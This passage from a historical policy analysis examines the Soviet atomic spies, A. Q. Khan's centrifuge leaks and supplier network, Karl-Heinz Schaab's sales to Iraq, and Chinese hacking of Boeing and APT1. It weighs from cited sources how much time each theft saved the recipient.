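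The Soviet leadership trusted neither its spies nor its scientists. In 1942, when Stalin was deciding whether to restart nuclear research, officials asked several scientists for advice without telling them about the intelligence from Britain. Peierls, once the other suspect in the Fuchs case, describes this in his 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the intelligence reports were planted and let only Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, see those from Britain.

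Kurchatov could therefore compare his colleagues' results with British work, and correct their course, without telling them how he knew. But this depended on how well one man could read and judge reports on every part of a large programme. Kurchatov's deputy, Yuli Khariton, and his team also tested everything in Fuchs's description of the bomb for themselves, because they could not be sure it was reliable. Hall's separate account helped them check it, since two spies who did not know about each other were unlikely to make the same mistake or pass on the same deception.

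Work on the Soviet bomb was slow until August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima showed Stalin how important the weapon was. On 20 August he signed an order that made the project the top national priority, according to Physics Today (1996). He also decided to follow the American route as closely as possible, which he believed was the fastest and most reliable. The Americans had shown that their bomb worked, while a new design might fail. According to the forum study, the scientists expected to be executed if the first test went wrong. Peierls describes a slightly milder threat, a list of scientific leaders whom the police would arrest.

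The Soviets' poor uranium ore was another reason to copy the plutonium bomb. A simpler type of bomb needed highly enriched uranium, which they would have struggled to produce from this ore, but the ore was adequate for making plutonium in a reactor. The first Soviet device, tested on 29 August 1949, was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier.

### How much time espionage saved

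Historians disagree widely about how much sooner the Soviets got the bomb because of the spies. The table includes estimates by Holloway and another historian, Michael Gordin, as reported in the forum study. It also includes an estimate by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, as reported in The Nation.

| Estimate by | Time saved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gordin | Perhaps none, but much less uncertainty | The Soviets had to check and adapt everything they received |
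| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months | Refers to Holloway and to a history based on KGB files |
| Holloway | They could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying | Soviet physics and radiochemistry were already strong |
| *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* | About two to three years | Checking a design should be easier than creating one |
| Albright and Kunstel | Two to five years | Two separate sources gave the Soviets complete and credible plans |

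Some of these figures differ less than they appear to. The forum study takes Holloway's dates to mean a saving of two to three years, but a bomb in early 1951 would have come only about sixteen months after the real one, which fits OSTI's minimum. The study also notes that Holloway's figure seems to be an informed guess rather than a calculation.

The claim that espionage saved the Soviets five years is hard to defend, because it implies that without spies their first test would have come in 1954. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and two well-informed physicists had estimated about 1951. None of the forecasters explicitly allowed for espionage. But the gap between their dates and the actual test in 1949 does not measure what the spies contributed, because the forecasters also failed to foresee how ruthlessly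 Stalin would drive the programme.

Gordin's suggestion that spying saved no time also seems too extreme, although he has a good reason for it. Wellerstein agrees with Gordin that the Soviets redid all of the work independently, and thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify. But the forum study is probably right that a team with a design to check will usually finish before a team that has to come up with one, especially if it hears early which approaches work. Gordin also concedes that the spies reduced the risk of an expensive mistake.

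Participants had their own reasons to raise or lower estimates of how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb project. After the Cold War, some Soviet intelligence veterans claimed much of the credit for the bomb. Khariton and a colleague, Yuri Smirnov, rejected this in *The Khariton version* and insisted that Soviet physicists had been responsible. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* quotes a senior Russian intelligence official who sided with the scientists, although he had no obvious interest in playing down his own service's achievement. He said that nobody could simply look at a bomb and copy it.

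It is also unclear what "without espionage" should mean. Days after Hiroshima, the United States published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report. Soviet engineers used it as a guide to producing bomb material and as a checklist of problems, while the spies filled in some of what it left out. If a historian imagines the Soviet project without only the spies, the Soviets still have this report and know that a bomb is possible.

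The strongest reason to prefer a low estimate is that the Soviets lacked materials and industrial capacity, which spies could not supply. Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Gordin thinks this shortage and the ruined state of Soviet heavy industry slowed the programme most. Kurchatov's team could not build even an experimental reactor during the war because they lacked the uranium and the heavy water or pure graphite it required. After the war the Soviets took uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and prisoners mined more in Central Asia. The first Soviet reactor ran in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and the reactor that made plutonium for the bomb did not start until June 1948.

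By then Khariton's team had had Fuchs's description for three years. However good it was, they could not have tested a bomb much earlier, and they might have worked out their own design while they waited. The spies' information about which route to take and about producing the material may have saved more time than the design did. But Wellerstein notes that the Soviets still had to work out most of the production methods themselves.

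The same Soviet scientists developed a hydrogen bomb with little help. Fuchs had reported on an early American discussion of the idea, but Holloway found that its proposals were misleading and found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear device based on a different principle in August 1953. The comparison is imperfect because they already had experience with fission bombs, but it makes Holloway's confidence in Soviet physics easier to accept. The most plausible estimate seems to be that spying saved them one or two years on the fission bomb.

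Even a one-year delay in the Soviet bomb may have mattered. The forum study argues that Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected his own bomb to deter the Americans. If so, a Soviet test in 1951 might have delayed or prevented the Korean War. This argument depends on knowing Stalin's thinking, and Peierls warned that the sources on his intentions can sometimes offer only speculation.

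## A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about gas centrifuges in the Netherlands, went home with the designs and ran the laboratory that built the machines. Klaus Fuchs, by contrast, sent documents to the Soviet Union but never worked on its bomb. In December 1979 a British member of parliament called Khan's leak more devastating than those of Fuchs and Alan Nunn May, another atomic spy (Hansard, 1979).

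The technology leaked a second time when Khan sold it from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He was less clearly a rogue insider in this case, because senior Pakistani officials may have approved the sales.

### A translator at Almelo

British, Dutch and German partners founded Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium for power stations. The Dutch partner, UCN, gave some of its research to FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, which hired Khan in May 1972. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* describes his security check as very light. He filled in a questionnaire, claiming that he would soon become a Dutch citizen and that his South African wife was Dutch.

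Khan's job was to study metals for centrifuge parts, so he needed some secret information. He saw much more because his employers needed a translator. UCN was in a hurry to set up the G-2, a German centrifuge, in the Netherlands, and a veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that Khan got so much of the G-2 design data because of this rush. At UCN's site in Almelo, he spent several days in an area called the "brain box". *Part 1* (2021), a summary of British archive papers on the affair, reports that people also saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area.

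FDO also wanted some of its manufacturing reports in English. Khan offered to have his wife translate them, and the firm let him take them home. Some were classified as confidential, although Khan's clearance, according to Hobbs and Moran, covered only restricted work. The other details come from a secret Dutch government report of 1979, quoted in the broadcaster VPRO's press release *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005). Dutch officials concluded in the report that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

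Another British MP defended Urenco by pointing out that it had never employed Khan, but FDO and UCN had still given him access to Urenco's designs.

How much Khan took is still disputed. Dutch governments long maintained that he had obtained only outdated technology. VPRO argues that he also knew the 4M, the most advanced Dutch centrifuge of the time, citing an annex to the 1979 report that lists his work on the machine's metals, welds and documents. The annex shows that he knew parts of the machine, but not that he left with a complete design.

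The evidence for the other models is better because inspectors and intelligence agencies could study what the recipients built. The Dutch investigators concluded that Pakistan had copied a UCN centrifuge. Before 1992, Western intelligence agencies found that Pakistan had built two German models, the G-1 and G-2. Diplomats later told the Los Angeles Times that equipment in Libya was clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate (*Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*).

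### The photographer's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, tried several times to warn his employers. By his account, Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and he received more than one offer of a free ticket to Pakistan. The Dutch Interior Ministry memo *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) accepts that he phoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975. He told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

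Security concerns led to Khan's removal from centrifuge work in 1975. But he kept what he already knew, and the move may have warned him that it was time to leave. That December he travelled to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and did not return. FDO kept him on its staff until March 1976.

Veerman also raised the matter with his manager during a car journey in 1976, but only in general terms, because he knew that the manager and Khan got on well. In September 1976 he gave the parent company's directors a detailed account, with an officer of the Dutch security service present. Veerman later told the police that he had warned his managers while Khan was still at FDO, but the official inquiries found that he first reported specific suspicions at the September meeting.

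By then FDO was doing business with Pakistan. The firm's lawyer recalled an investigation into parts it had sent there at Khan's request. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a collection of released documents, includes a summary of FDO's Pakistani deals among the annexes to the 1979 report.

In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph items that were state secrets. According to Veerman, a director said the letter would be dangerous for the firm if the police found it, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The National Ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the security service, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later judged a connection with his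 reports likely.

The case suggests that colleagues may be well placed to notice a suspicious insider, but managers may not listen if the warning is vague or bad for business. Officials may also not have been looking for such a case. *Part 1* notes that they may not have recognised Pakistan as a proliferation risk in the mid to late 1970s.

### The failed prosecution

The Dutch were also slow to tell their partners. In January 1980, the MP who had compared Khan with Fuchs asked why Britain had learned of the breach only four years after the Dutch did (Hansard, 1980).

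The following month the Dutch government sent its parliament an edited version of the 1979 report. The officials could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. But they thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time in building a pilot plant, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. The edited version did not mention the 4M. The government did not release the original, listed as the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), until December 2005.

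Prosecutors opened a case against Khan in February 1981 but did not issue an arrest warrant, because they had no prospect of getting him extradited. The Rijksarchiefinspectie, the Dutch archives inspectorate, describes the rest of the case in its report on the missing case file, *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005). On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. He appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the appeal court declared the summons void, which annulled the conviction but did not clear him of the theft. Prosecutors could have summoned him again but dropped the case.

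In 2005 the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers spoke publicly about suspected interference by the CIA. The suspicion is hard to check because most of the criminal file is missing. The inspectors found only the two court rulings. They thought the rest might have been destroyed but could not rule out other explanations.

### Why the suppliers mattered

Pakistan needed materials and precisely made parts as well as drawings. Some centrifuges, for example, use maraging steel, a very strong alloy that is hard to make. Pakistan lacked much of the necessary technology, so its quickest option was to buy parts from companies that already supplied Europe's enrichment industry.

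A Dutch official told Time that Khan had used the papers he translated to compile a complete list of the subcontractors and suppliers. Bunn (2009), in *Corruption and Nuclear Proliferation*, adds that Khan left with a network of personal contacts. One of them was Henk Slebos, who had studied with Khan in the Netherlands and visited him at FDO. He became one of Khan's main suppliers.

Pakistan was soon buying from Dutch industry. A diplomatic cable published by the National Security Archive describes a law student's claim that a company in Tilburg, Van Doorne Transmissie, sent 6,200 steel tubes to Pakistan's centrifuge project in 1976 without an export licence. The cable's source is a student newspaper article, but Dutch officials had already reported a shipment of about that size without naming the supplier.

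Export controls covered expertise poorly. In another cable from the National Security Archive, Dutch officials admitted they could not control engineering advice, even for a sensitive nuclear plant, unless the advice was classified or came from a firm connected with the Dutch centrifuge programme. In June 1980 the Netherlands was still planning to add technical documents to its export controls, according to Hansard (1980).

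Khan did not create Pakistan's purchasing system. *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation*, by Boureston and Russell, describes a buyer for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission who befriended a West German manager in early 1975, while Khan was still at FDO, and gave him a long shopping list. Khan could tell such buyers what equipment a centrifuge plant needed and which firms had made it before. He also persuaded Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to let him control large sums of money without supervision. Bunn describes how Khan used this money to corrupt suppliers, several of whom knew they were helping to build a bomb.

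In *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, a report for Greenpeace, Boer, van der Keur and colleagues (2004) attribute Khan's success partly to deliberate and unwitting help from former teachers and colleagues. An outsider could have copied the list of suppliers, but would have found it much harder to get such help.

By late 1978 London and Washington were finding traces of Pakistan's secret buying organisations, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. Pakistan had been buying abroad for more than three years by then.

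### The designs change hands again

Khan and his associates later turned the purchasing network into an export business. Gotthard Lerch, a German who had supplied Pakistan while working for the firm Leybold-Heraeus, reportedly started the dealings with Iran in the 1980s. Bunn writes that Lerch arranged for the network to provide designs and components for $10 million and kept $3 million of it.

Other middlemen included B. S. A. Tahir, who owned a computer company, and Gerhard Wisser, a friend of Lerch's who brought in the manager of a South African engineering firm. Boureston and Russell describe transit points in Dubai and Turkey and manufacturing in Malaysia and South Africa. People or firms in some twenty countries took part, though some may not have known what the parts were for. Managers of a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge components for Libya said they thought their customer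 was in the oil industry.

The table lists the main deliveries described by Nuclear Engineering International. The P-1 was an early Pakistani centrifuge based on a Urenco design, and the P-2 was a more advanced one.

| Recipient | What it received | When |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge blueprints, some 2,000 components and some partly assembled units, bought through middlemen or directly | Blueprints in about 1987, components up to 1997 |
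| Libya | 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200 | 1997 |
| Libya | Two P-2 centrifuges for testing, then the first parts of an order for 10,000 more | 2000, then from December 2002 |
| North Korea | Centrifuge designs, a few assembled machines, uranium gas and a list of equipment to buy | Mostly from the late 1990s |

The North Korean entry is the least certain, because it rests largely on press reports of what Khan admitted. Libya also received a detailed bomb design, according to Bunn.

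In 2003 Western governments intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Foreign intelligence services had also recruited an insider in Khan's network as an informant: Urs Tinner, the son of one of Khan's original suppliers. That December Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme and provided detailed information on its dealings with the network.

Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that he admitted selling to all three countries between 1986 and 1993. Those dates cannot cover all his sales, because the largest known deliveries to Libya came later.

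### Did Pakistan approve the sales?

Pakistan officially maintains that Khan was the only senior official involved. Bunn finds this hard to accept, because the network removed entire centrifuges from Khan's laboratory and flew them abroad on Pakistani military aircraft. If nobody approved this, security at one of the country's most sensitive sites failed on an enormous scale.

That kind of failure is possible. Khan reportedly paid successive officers in charge of the laboratory's security, as well as other officials. Pakistan's anti-corruption bureau compiled a dossier of 700 to 800 pages on him, which reportedly listed about $8 million in bank accounts and at least nine houses. It did not prosecute, because he was so powerful that a case might have brought down the bureau. His wealth shows that he profited personally, but not whether he had permission.

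There are also signs that officials were involved. Bunn reports strong suggestions that General Aslam Beg, the chief of army staff, authorised the first transfers to Iran to build an alliance against the West. But Beg became army chief only in August 1988, and Iran says it received blueprints in about 1987. He could still have approved later deliveries, or approved the first ones from an earlier post.

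North Korea's case looks more like a deal between governments. Boureston and Russell cite earlier research describing it as a trade of North Korean missile technology for enrichment technology. Pakistan's armed forces wanted missiles, but a scientist acting for himself would have had little use for them.

Bunn concludes that official approval and corruption were probably both involved, which seems the most plausible explanation. This conclusion is unlikely to be tested soon. After Khan confessed, the government put him under house arrest, which also kept American officials and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from questioning him.

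If Khan sold the centrifuges without permission, he was a volunteer insider at his own laboratory, and better guards or stricter accounting might have stopped him. If officials with authority over the programme approved the sales, the sales were a state transfer rather than a theft from Pakistan. In that case, screening the laboratory's staff would have achieved nothing, because Khan was doing what his superiors allowed. Other countries could only have put pressure on Pakistan's government, pursued the middlemen or stopped the cargo.

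Bribing guards does not make a sale official, because the guards had no authority to give centrifuges away. It is less clear whether a sale would be official if a general approved it without telling the prime minister. Tahir (2009), a blog and so a weak source, describes power in Pakistan between 1988 and 1999 as divided between the president, the army and the prime minister, with civilians having little say in nuclear matters. Under that arrangement, one part of the state may authorise a sale that another part would consider theft.

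This also affects how researchers count cases. They could record the same history as two insider thefts, or as one insider theft followed by several state transfers. The distinction made little practical difference to Urenco, because it had lost control of the designs in 1975.

### Pakistan, Iran and Libya compared

Khan later claimed that his laboratory had first enriched uranium in 1978, less than three years after he left the Netherlands. Enriching a first sample is much easier than running a plant. By 1992 at the latest, Pakistan could make enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

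Iran was much slower. After its ten-year effort to get a centrifuge working, it spent five more years building and mechanically testing machines. From 2002 it assembled and installed cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) at Natanz. Suppliers are believed to have trained Iranian staff during this time, so the programme did not depend on documents alone.

Libya became interested in enrichment in the early 1980s. It bought better equipment than Iran had started with, and Khan and his suppliers reportedly provided assembly and test manuals. Yet by its own account, Libya never got a centrifuge working. When IAEA inspectors arrived in January 2004, they found the components, the supporting equipment and a large precision workshop still in their boxes.

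Libya's two decades without a working machine are stronger evidence of incompetence than the unopened boxes, because the large P-2 order had begun to arrive only a year earlier. Libya could buy the contents of a centrifuge plant, but it lacked an organisation that could assemble one and fix what went wrong.

The comparison cannot isolate Khan's contribution. Pakistan gave its bomb a higher priority than Libya did, and Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988. Pakistan might also have built centrifuges without him, as Kemp's argument implies. An American contractor's study, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, had similarly found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. That fits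 the Dutch officials' view that Khan saved Pakistan time.

### Karl-Heinz Schaab and Iraq

Karl-Heinz Schaab was a German engineer at MAN Technologie, which supplied Urenco with carbon-fibre rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge. He left because he felt the firm had not promoted him fairly, and started a small business that was often short of work. In the mid-1980s, his former colleague Bruno Stemmler and another businessman introduced him to Iraqi buyers.

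Boureston and Russell report that Schaab sold Iraq classified MAN centrifuge blueprints for $40,000, along with 36 carbon-fibre rotors. He made some rotors himself and travelled to Baghdad to install a test rotor in a laboratory. They put his total earnings at about $1 million, while Bunn says he received millions.

They also differ about what he knew. Boureston and Russell write that he trusted Stemmler and did not question the purpose the Iraqis gave him. Bunn lists him among the corrupt suppliers, but says only that most such suppliers to other countries knew their work was for nuclear weapons. A centrifuge expert with classified drawings must at least have had reason to question that purpose.

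Schaab had left MAN before he made these sales, but anything he learned or copied there still counts as taken by an insider. Like Khan, he had worked for a contractor. Urenco investigated its security in the 1990s and found no evidence that its staff had been involved, but it severely limited access for consultants and contract firms. The Dutch had already tightened security after Khan, but Germany had not learned from their experience.

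Schaab's help had a very different result from Khan's. Bunn cites an estimate that it sped up the Iraqi programme "by many months, if not years", and Iraq planned to have 500 centrifuges running together in 1996. The 1991 Gulf War ended that plan before Iraq could finish, and inspectors then began dismantling the programme. Nobody can know whether Iraq would otherwise have met its 1996 target.

### What came with the person

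Khan and Schaab could both tell their buyers which drawings mattered and show them how to use the equipment. Khan could also judge whether a supplier's offer was good, and he had enough standing to persuade a prime minister to pay for it. He stayed for decades, so Pakistan could keep asking him questions as the work changed. Schaab's help to Iraq was more limited, since he sold parts and advice but did not run the programme.

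Even Khan did not bring everything with him. His 1977 letter to Veerman suggests that he still needed secret material more than a year after he left and expected a former colleague to provide it. An outsider with the same drawings would have had the same gaps and probably no contact at FDO to ask for help.

Former employees are difficult to control because they keep their skills and contacts after they leave. Lerch, for example, had to resign after the German government questioned his dealings with Pakistan. He moved to Switzerland in 1983 and kept supplying Khan's network from there for two decades. Bunn argues that programmes to find civilian work for weapons scientists should therefore include people who have already left their institutes.

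## Theft from outside by computer intrusion

Khan and Schaab knew which designs were worth taking because they had worked on centrifuges. Hackers who break into a company's network usually know much less about what it makes and have nobody inside to advise them. But they can copy far more than an employee could carry home, and do it from another country.

### How an intrusion turns into a loss

Intruders often get into a company's network by deceiving an employee. At first they can reach only what that employee's computer can reach, so they look for other machines and accounts with wider access. They then have to find the valuable files among everything else the company stores and copy them out unnoticed.

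Hackers broke into Boeing in early 2010 to find files on the C-17, a military transport aircraft. They described their methods in unusual detail in messages that FBI agent Noel Neeman later quoted in a criminal complaint. The first row of the table is based on Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014), and the other rows are based on Paganini's *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors* (2014).

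| Stage | What intruders do | The Boeing hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Trick an employee into letting them in | Neeman describes emails with a link to malicious software as the general method |
| Wider access | Move to computers with more valuable contents | They counted 18 domains and 10,000 computers, and kept moving to avoid detection |
| Search | Work out which files matter | They found the C-17 material after "painstaking labor and slow groping" |
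| Copying out | Send the files away by an indirect route | They used at least three countries, including one on poor terms with the United States |

According to another of their emails, the files went through servers in places such as South Korea and Singapore to Hong Kong or Macao, and a courier always carried them from there into China. The hackers were trying to impress their customers, and Neeman warned that they might have exaggerated their success.

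### Su Bin and the C-17

These hackers had help from Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who also went by Stephen Su. He ran Lode-Tech, a small aviation company, and often travelled to the United States and Canada. Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, told Sciutto (*The Shadow War*, 2019) that people in the industry liked him. Carr (*Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*, 2014) notes that Lode-Tech shared space with Boeing at an aviation fair in Beijing, and thinks such contacts put Su in an excellent position to recognise valuable data.

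Su later admitted conspiring from October 2008 to March 2014 with two people in China, whom American prosecutors identified as military officers. He advised them on which people, companies and technologies to target, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*.

The best evidence of how they divided the work is in a court filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). On 21 January 2010 one of the officers emailed Su at least four lists of files on servers he had reached. One list was about 321 pages long and another about 1,381. The officer wanted to know what the files were and which were important. Five days later Su sent back a 1,467-page list in which he had highlighted 146 files or folders. At least nineteen of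 these had names that referred to tests, including a spreadsheet on load testing.

On 2 February Su sent the officer his estimates of what various kinds of C-17 files were worth. He had shown some of the stolen files to experts in China and reported that nobody in the industry had seen them before. He also translated documents and wrote reports addressed to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff.

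At his sentencing, Su claimed that the officers could have managed without him. Prosecutors replied that without him the officers would not have known whom to target, what to steal or how to explain why it mattered. Both sides had a stake in the question, because a minor role would have meant a shorter sentence. The emails support the prosecutors on the choice of files, because the officer had asked for help choosing them. But the Chinese military could presumably have found another aviation specialist. Hackers can therefore get some of the expertise they lack without recruiting anyone at the target.

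Su could not fully replace an insider. He knew enough about aircraft to see that a load test was worth having, but he had not worked on the C-17 and could not have explained why Boeing's engineers changed a part after a test. Fuchs, by contrast, could answer questions about calculations he had done himself.

Under the definitions used here, this theft took the external route, because neither Su nor the officers had authorised access to Boeing's network. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* makes this slightly less clear by saying that Su used his business contacts to gain "eventually unfettered entry into company files". If one of those contacts had knowingly let the hackers in, the case would count as a combined operation, but Su's admissions describe hacking and mention no inside helper.

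The amount they took is also uncertain. According to Courthouse News, the complaint gives a figure of 630,000 files on the C-17, totalling 65 gigabytes, while the prosecutors' 2016 filing cites 85,000 files that the hackers claimed to have stolen. Segal writes in *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* that the stolen data included detailed drawings, measurements of the wings and fuselage, outlines of the wiring and flight test data. In 2014 there was no evidence that any of the C-17 data was classified, but at least one manual contained information that required an export licence.

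Canadian police arrested Su in the summer of 2014, and he pleaded guilty in March 2016. Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison, Su asked for 30, and the judge sentenced him to 46.

### What the hackers got from the fighter programmes

Su's partners also obtained documents on two American stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35. The amount seems small compared with the C-17 files, but the court papers describe two of the documents in detail.

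In April 2010 one of the officers sent Su pictures of a presentation about the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22. The engineer who wrote it told the court that a reader could use the presentation to reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher. But he was describing the whole presentation, which was over 140 pages long. The FBI had shown him only five images from Su's emails, and the hackers may not have had the rest.

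The F-35 document was a flight test plan, which Su translated into Chinese and emailed to one of the officers in May 2012. John Korstian, the Lockheed Martin engineer responsible for the original, said it had taken about 59,959 hours of work. The plan specified how many aircraft and flights the tests would need, which instruments to use, and how to find the limits of the aircraft's performance. A reader would have learned a good deal from it about organising a test programme, but much less about building the aircraft.

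Investigators could not always tell which company the hackers had stolen from, because contractors shared documents and passed parts of the work to subcontractors. This sharing is a particular weakness of large weapons programmes, because an intruder can steal a file from a supplier with poor security even if the prime contractor protects its own copy well.

Su was probably not the first person involved in stealing F-35 data. MiGFlug, a company blog and therefore a weak source, mentions an alleged intrusion between 2007 and 2009 called Byzantine Hades. The documents in Su's emails are much firmer evidence, although they cover only a tiny part of the programme.

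### APT1 and its 141 victims

Su's group targeted a few aircraft programmes, but other Chinese hackers stole from whole industries. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published *APT1*, a report on a group that it linked to Unit 61398 of the Chinese military. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter 2013) says that the group had spied on 141 victims since 2006.

Mandiant saw the group take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months, about a hundred times what Su's partners claimed to have taken on the C-17. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into the networks of at least 17 new victims in ten industries. It kept access to a network for 356 days on average and 1,764 days at the longest, according to Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*.

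Hackers can steal more material than insiders. All the Soviet Union's spies in the Manhattan Project delivered about 10,000 pages, whereas the list of files that Su marked up was itself 1,467 pages long. Hackers' advantage in time is smaller. Fuchs spied for about eight years, longer than any intrusion Mandiant recorded.

Hackers can also try again more easily and safely than an intelligence officer who approaches engineers in person. If one employee ignores a malicious email, the sender can write to another. CIO's *Chinese Government's Link to Cyber Espionage Clearer Than Ever* describes how the hacking group APT1 returned to the same networks over months or years and took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results and business plans.

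Distance also protects hackers from arrest. Su went to prison because he had an office and a home in Canada, where the police could arrest him. His partners were still at large when he pleaded guilty, even though American officials had emails with images of their military identity cards.

All this takes a large organisation. Mandiant estimated that Unit 61398 had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of staff and that its hackers needed extensive support from linguists and researchers, according to Dice's *Hacker Group Connected to Chinese Military* (2013). More stolen data means more work for the people who read it, few of whom will have worked with the technology.

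According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US security firm accuses Chinese military unit of cyber espionage*, China's Foreign Ministry called Mandiant's report "groundless". Mandiant sells protection against hackers, so it had a commercial reason to make the threat look serious. But it released some 3,000 technical indicators that other defenders could compare with their own records, and American prosecutors charged five officers of the same unit in May 2014. The count of 141 victims includes only those Mandiant knew about.

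### Gilli and Gilli on complexity

It is much harder to say what China gained. The Washington Post quotes Keith Alexander, a former head of America's National Security Agency, who worried about "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", and Richard Clarke, another former American official, who thought China could steal all of America's research and development.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that such fears are exaggerated. They respond to an older idea in international relations, the "advantage of backwardness", which holds that a country that starts late can catch up quickly by using the leaders' research without paying for it. On this view, globalisation and better communications should make catching up even easier.

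Gilli and Gilli accept that information travels more easily than it used to, but think growing complexity has more than offset the benefit. Engineers cannot design a modern fighter's shape, engine, radar and software separately, because a change to one part changes what the others must do. They discover many of the resulting faults only during testing, and much of what they learn from fixing them stays within their organisation. A country that steals the drawings still needs laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers of a similar standard to match the aircraft's performance.

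MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about tacit knowledge, but Gilli and Gilli add a historical trend. If they are right, each generation of weapons should be harder to copy than the last. They compare Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which has more recently struggled to make its fighters as good as American ones.

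The comparison is suggestive, but the two imitators differed, as did the weapons. Imperial Germany was already a leading industrial power when it copied the British, while China's aerospace industry was far behind America's. China's difficulties may therefore come from its less advanced industry as well as from the complexity of stealth fighters. If so, they should shrink as its industry improves.

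### Engines and later Chinese aircraft

Aircraft engines are probably the best example in support of Gilli and Gilli's argument. The hottest turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they need internal cooling passages and very carefully grown crystals. A drawing gives the shape of a blade, but the manufacturer must also know how to cast thousands of blades without hidden flaws and how long each will last.

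China's Y-20 transport aircraft seems to fit this pattern. Business Insider reports that the stolen C-17 data probably contributed to it and that the two aircraft look alike, but acknowledges that nobody outside China knows whether its designers used the data. Beijing denies stealing American technology for its weapons. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013, about three years after the Boeing intrusion, so its designers had probably settled the basic layout before they could have studied the files.

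China's early Y-20s and J-20 stealth fighters flew on Russian engines. Boeing's files could not have helped much with engines, because Pratt & Whitney makes the ones for the C-17.

China was still looking for foreign engine know-how in 2017, when a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades was invited to give a talk there (Ingber, 2026, *Tricked and Extradited*). China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture between General Electric and the French company Safran. In 2025 the United States briefly suspended exports of engine technology to the airliner's manufacturer during a trade dispute, which would have put little pressure on China if it had had a replacement ready.

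Other developments fit the argument less well. Newer versions of the J-20 and the Y-20 have Chinese engines. In December 2024 people photographed two new tailless aircraft, apparently fighters, flying over Chinese cities. The United States had no tailless fighter in service for Chinese designers to copy, so they were evidently doing more than imitating. Photographs cannot show how well the aircraft perform or how long their engines last, which is what Gilli and Gilli mean by catching up. Still, the record since 2019 looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier, and the delay seems to have been longest for engines.

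### What a thief saves without making a copy

A summary of the Gilli and Gilli article goes further, claiming that imitation "no longer saves time or money". This is harder to accept, because a country that fails to reproduce an F-35 may still spend less on its own fighter after reading about someone else's.

The prosecutors in Su's case had to put a price on part of what he helped to steal. They chose seven C-17 manuals, which they estimated would have cost $1,875,020 to produce. A defence expert estimated $742,177.50, but he had not read the manuals. The seven manuals were a tiny fraction of the stolen files, even by the lower count.

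The F-35 test plan was probably worth more. At $200 an hour, the rate the Air Force used for the C-17 manuals, 59,959 hours of work would cost about $12 million. That is still very little for a programme costing billions, and China would not have saved all of it, because it would have had to adapt the plan to a different aircraft and to its own test sites.

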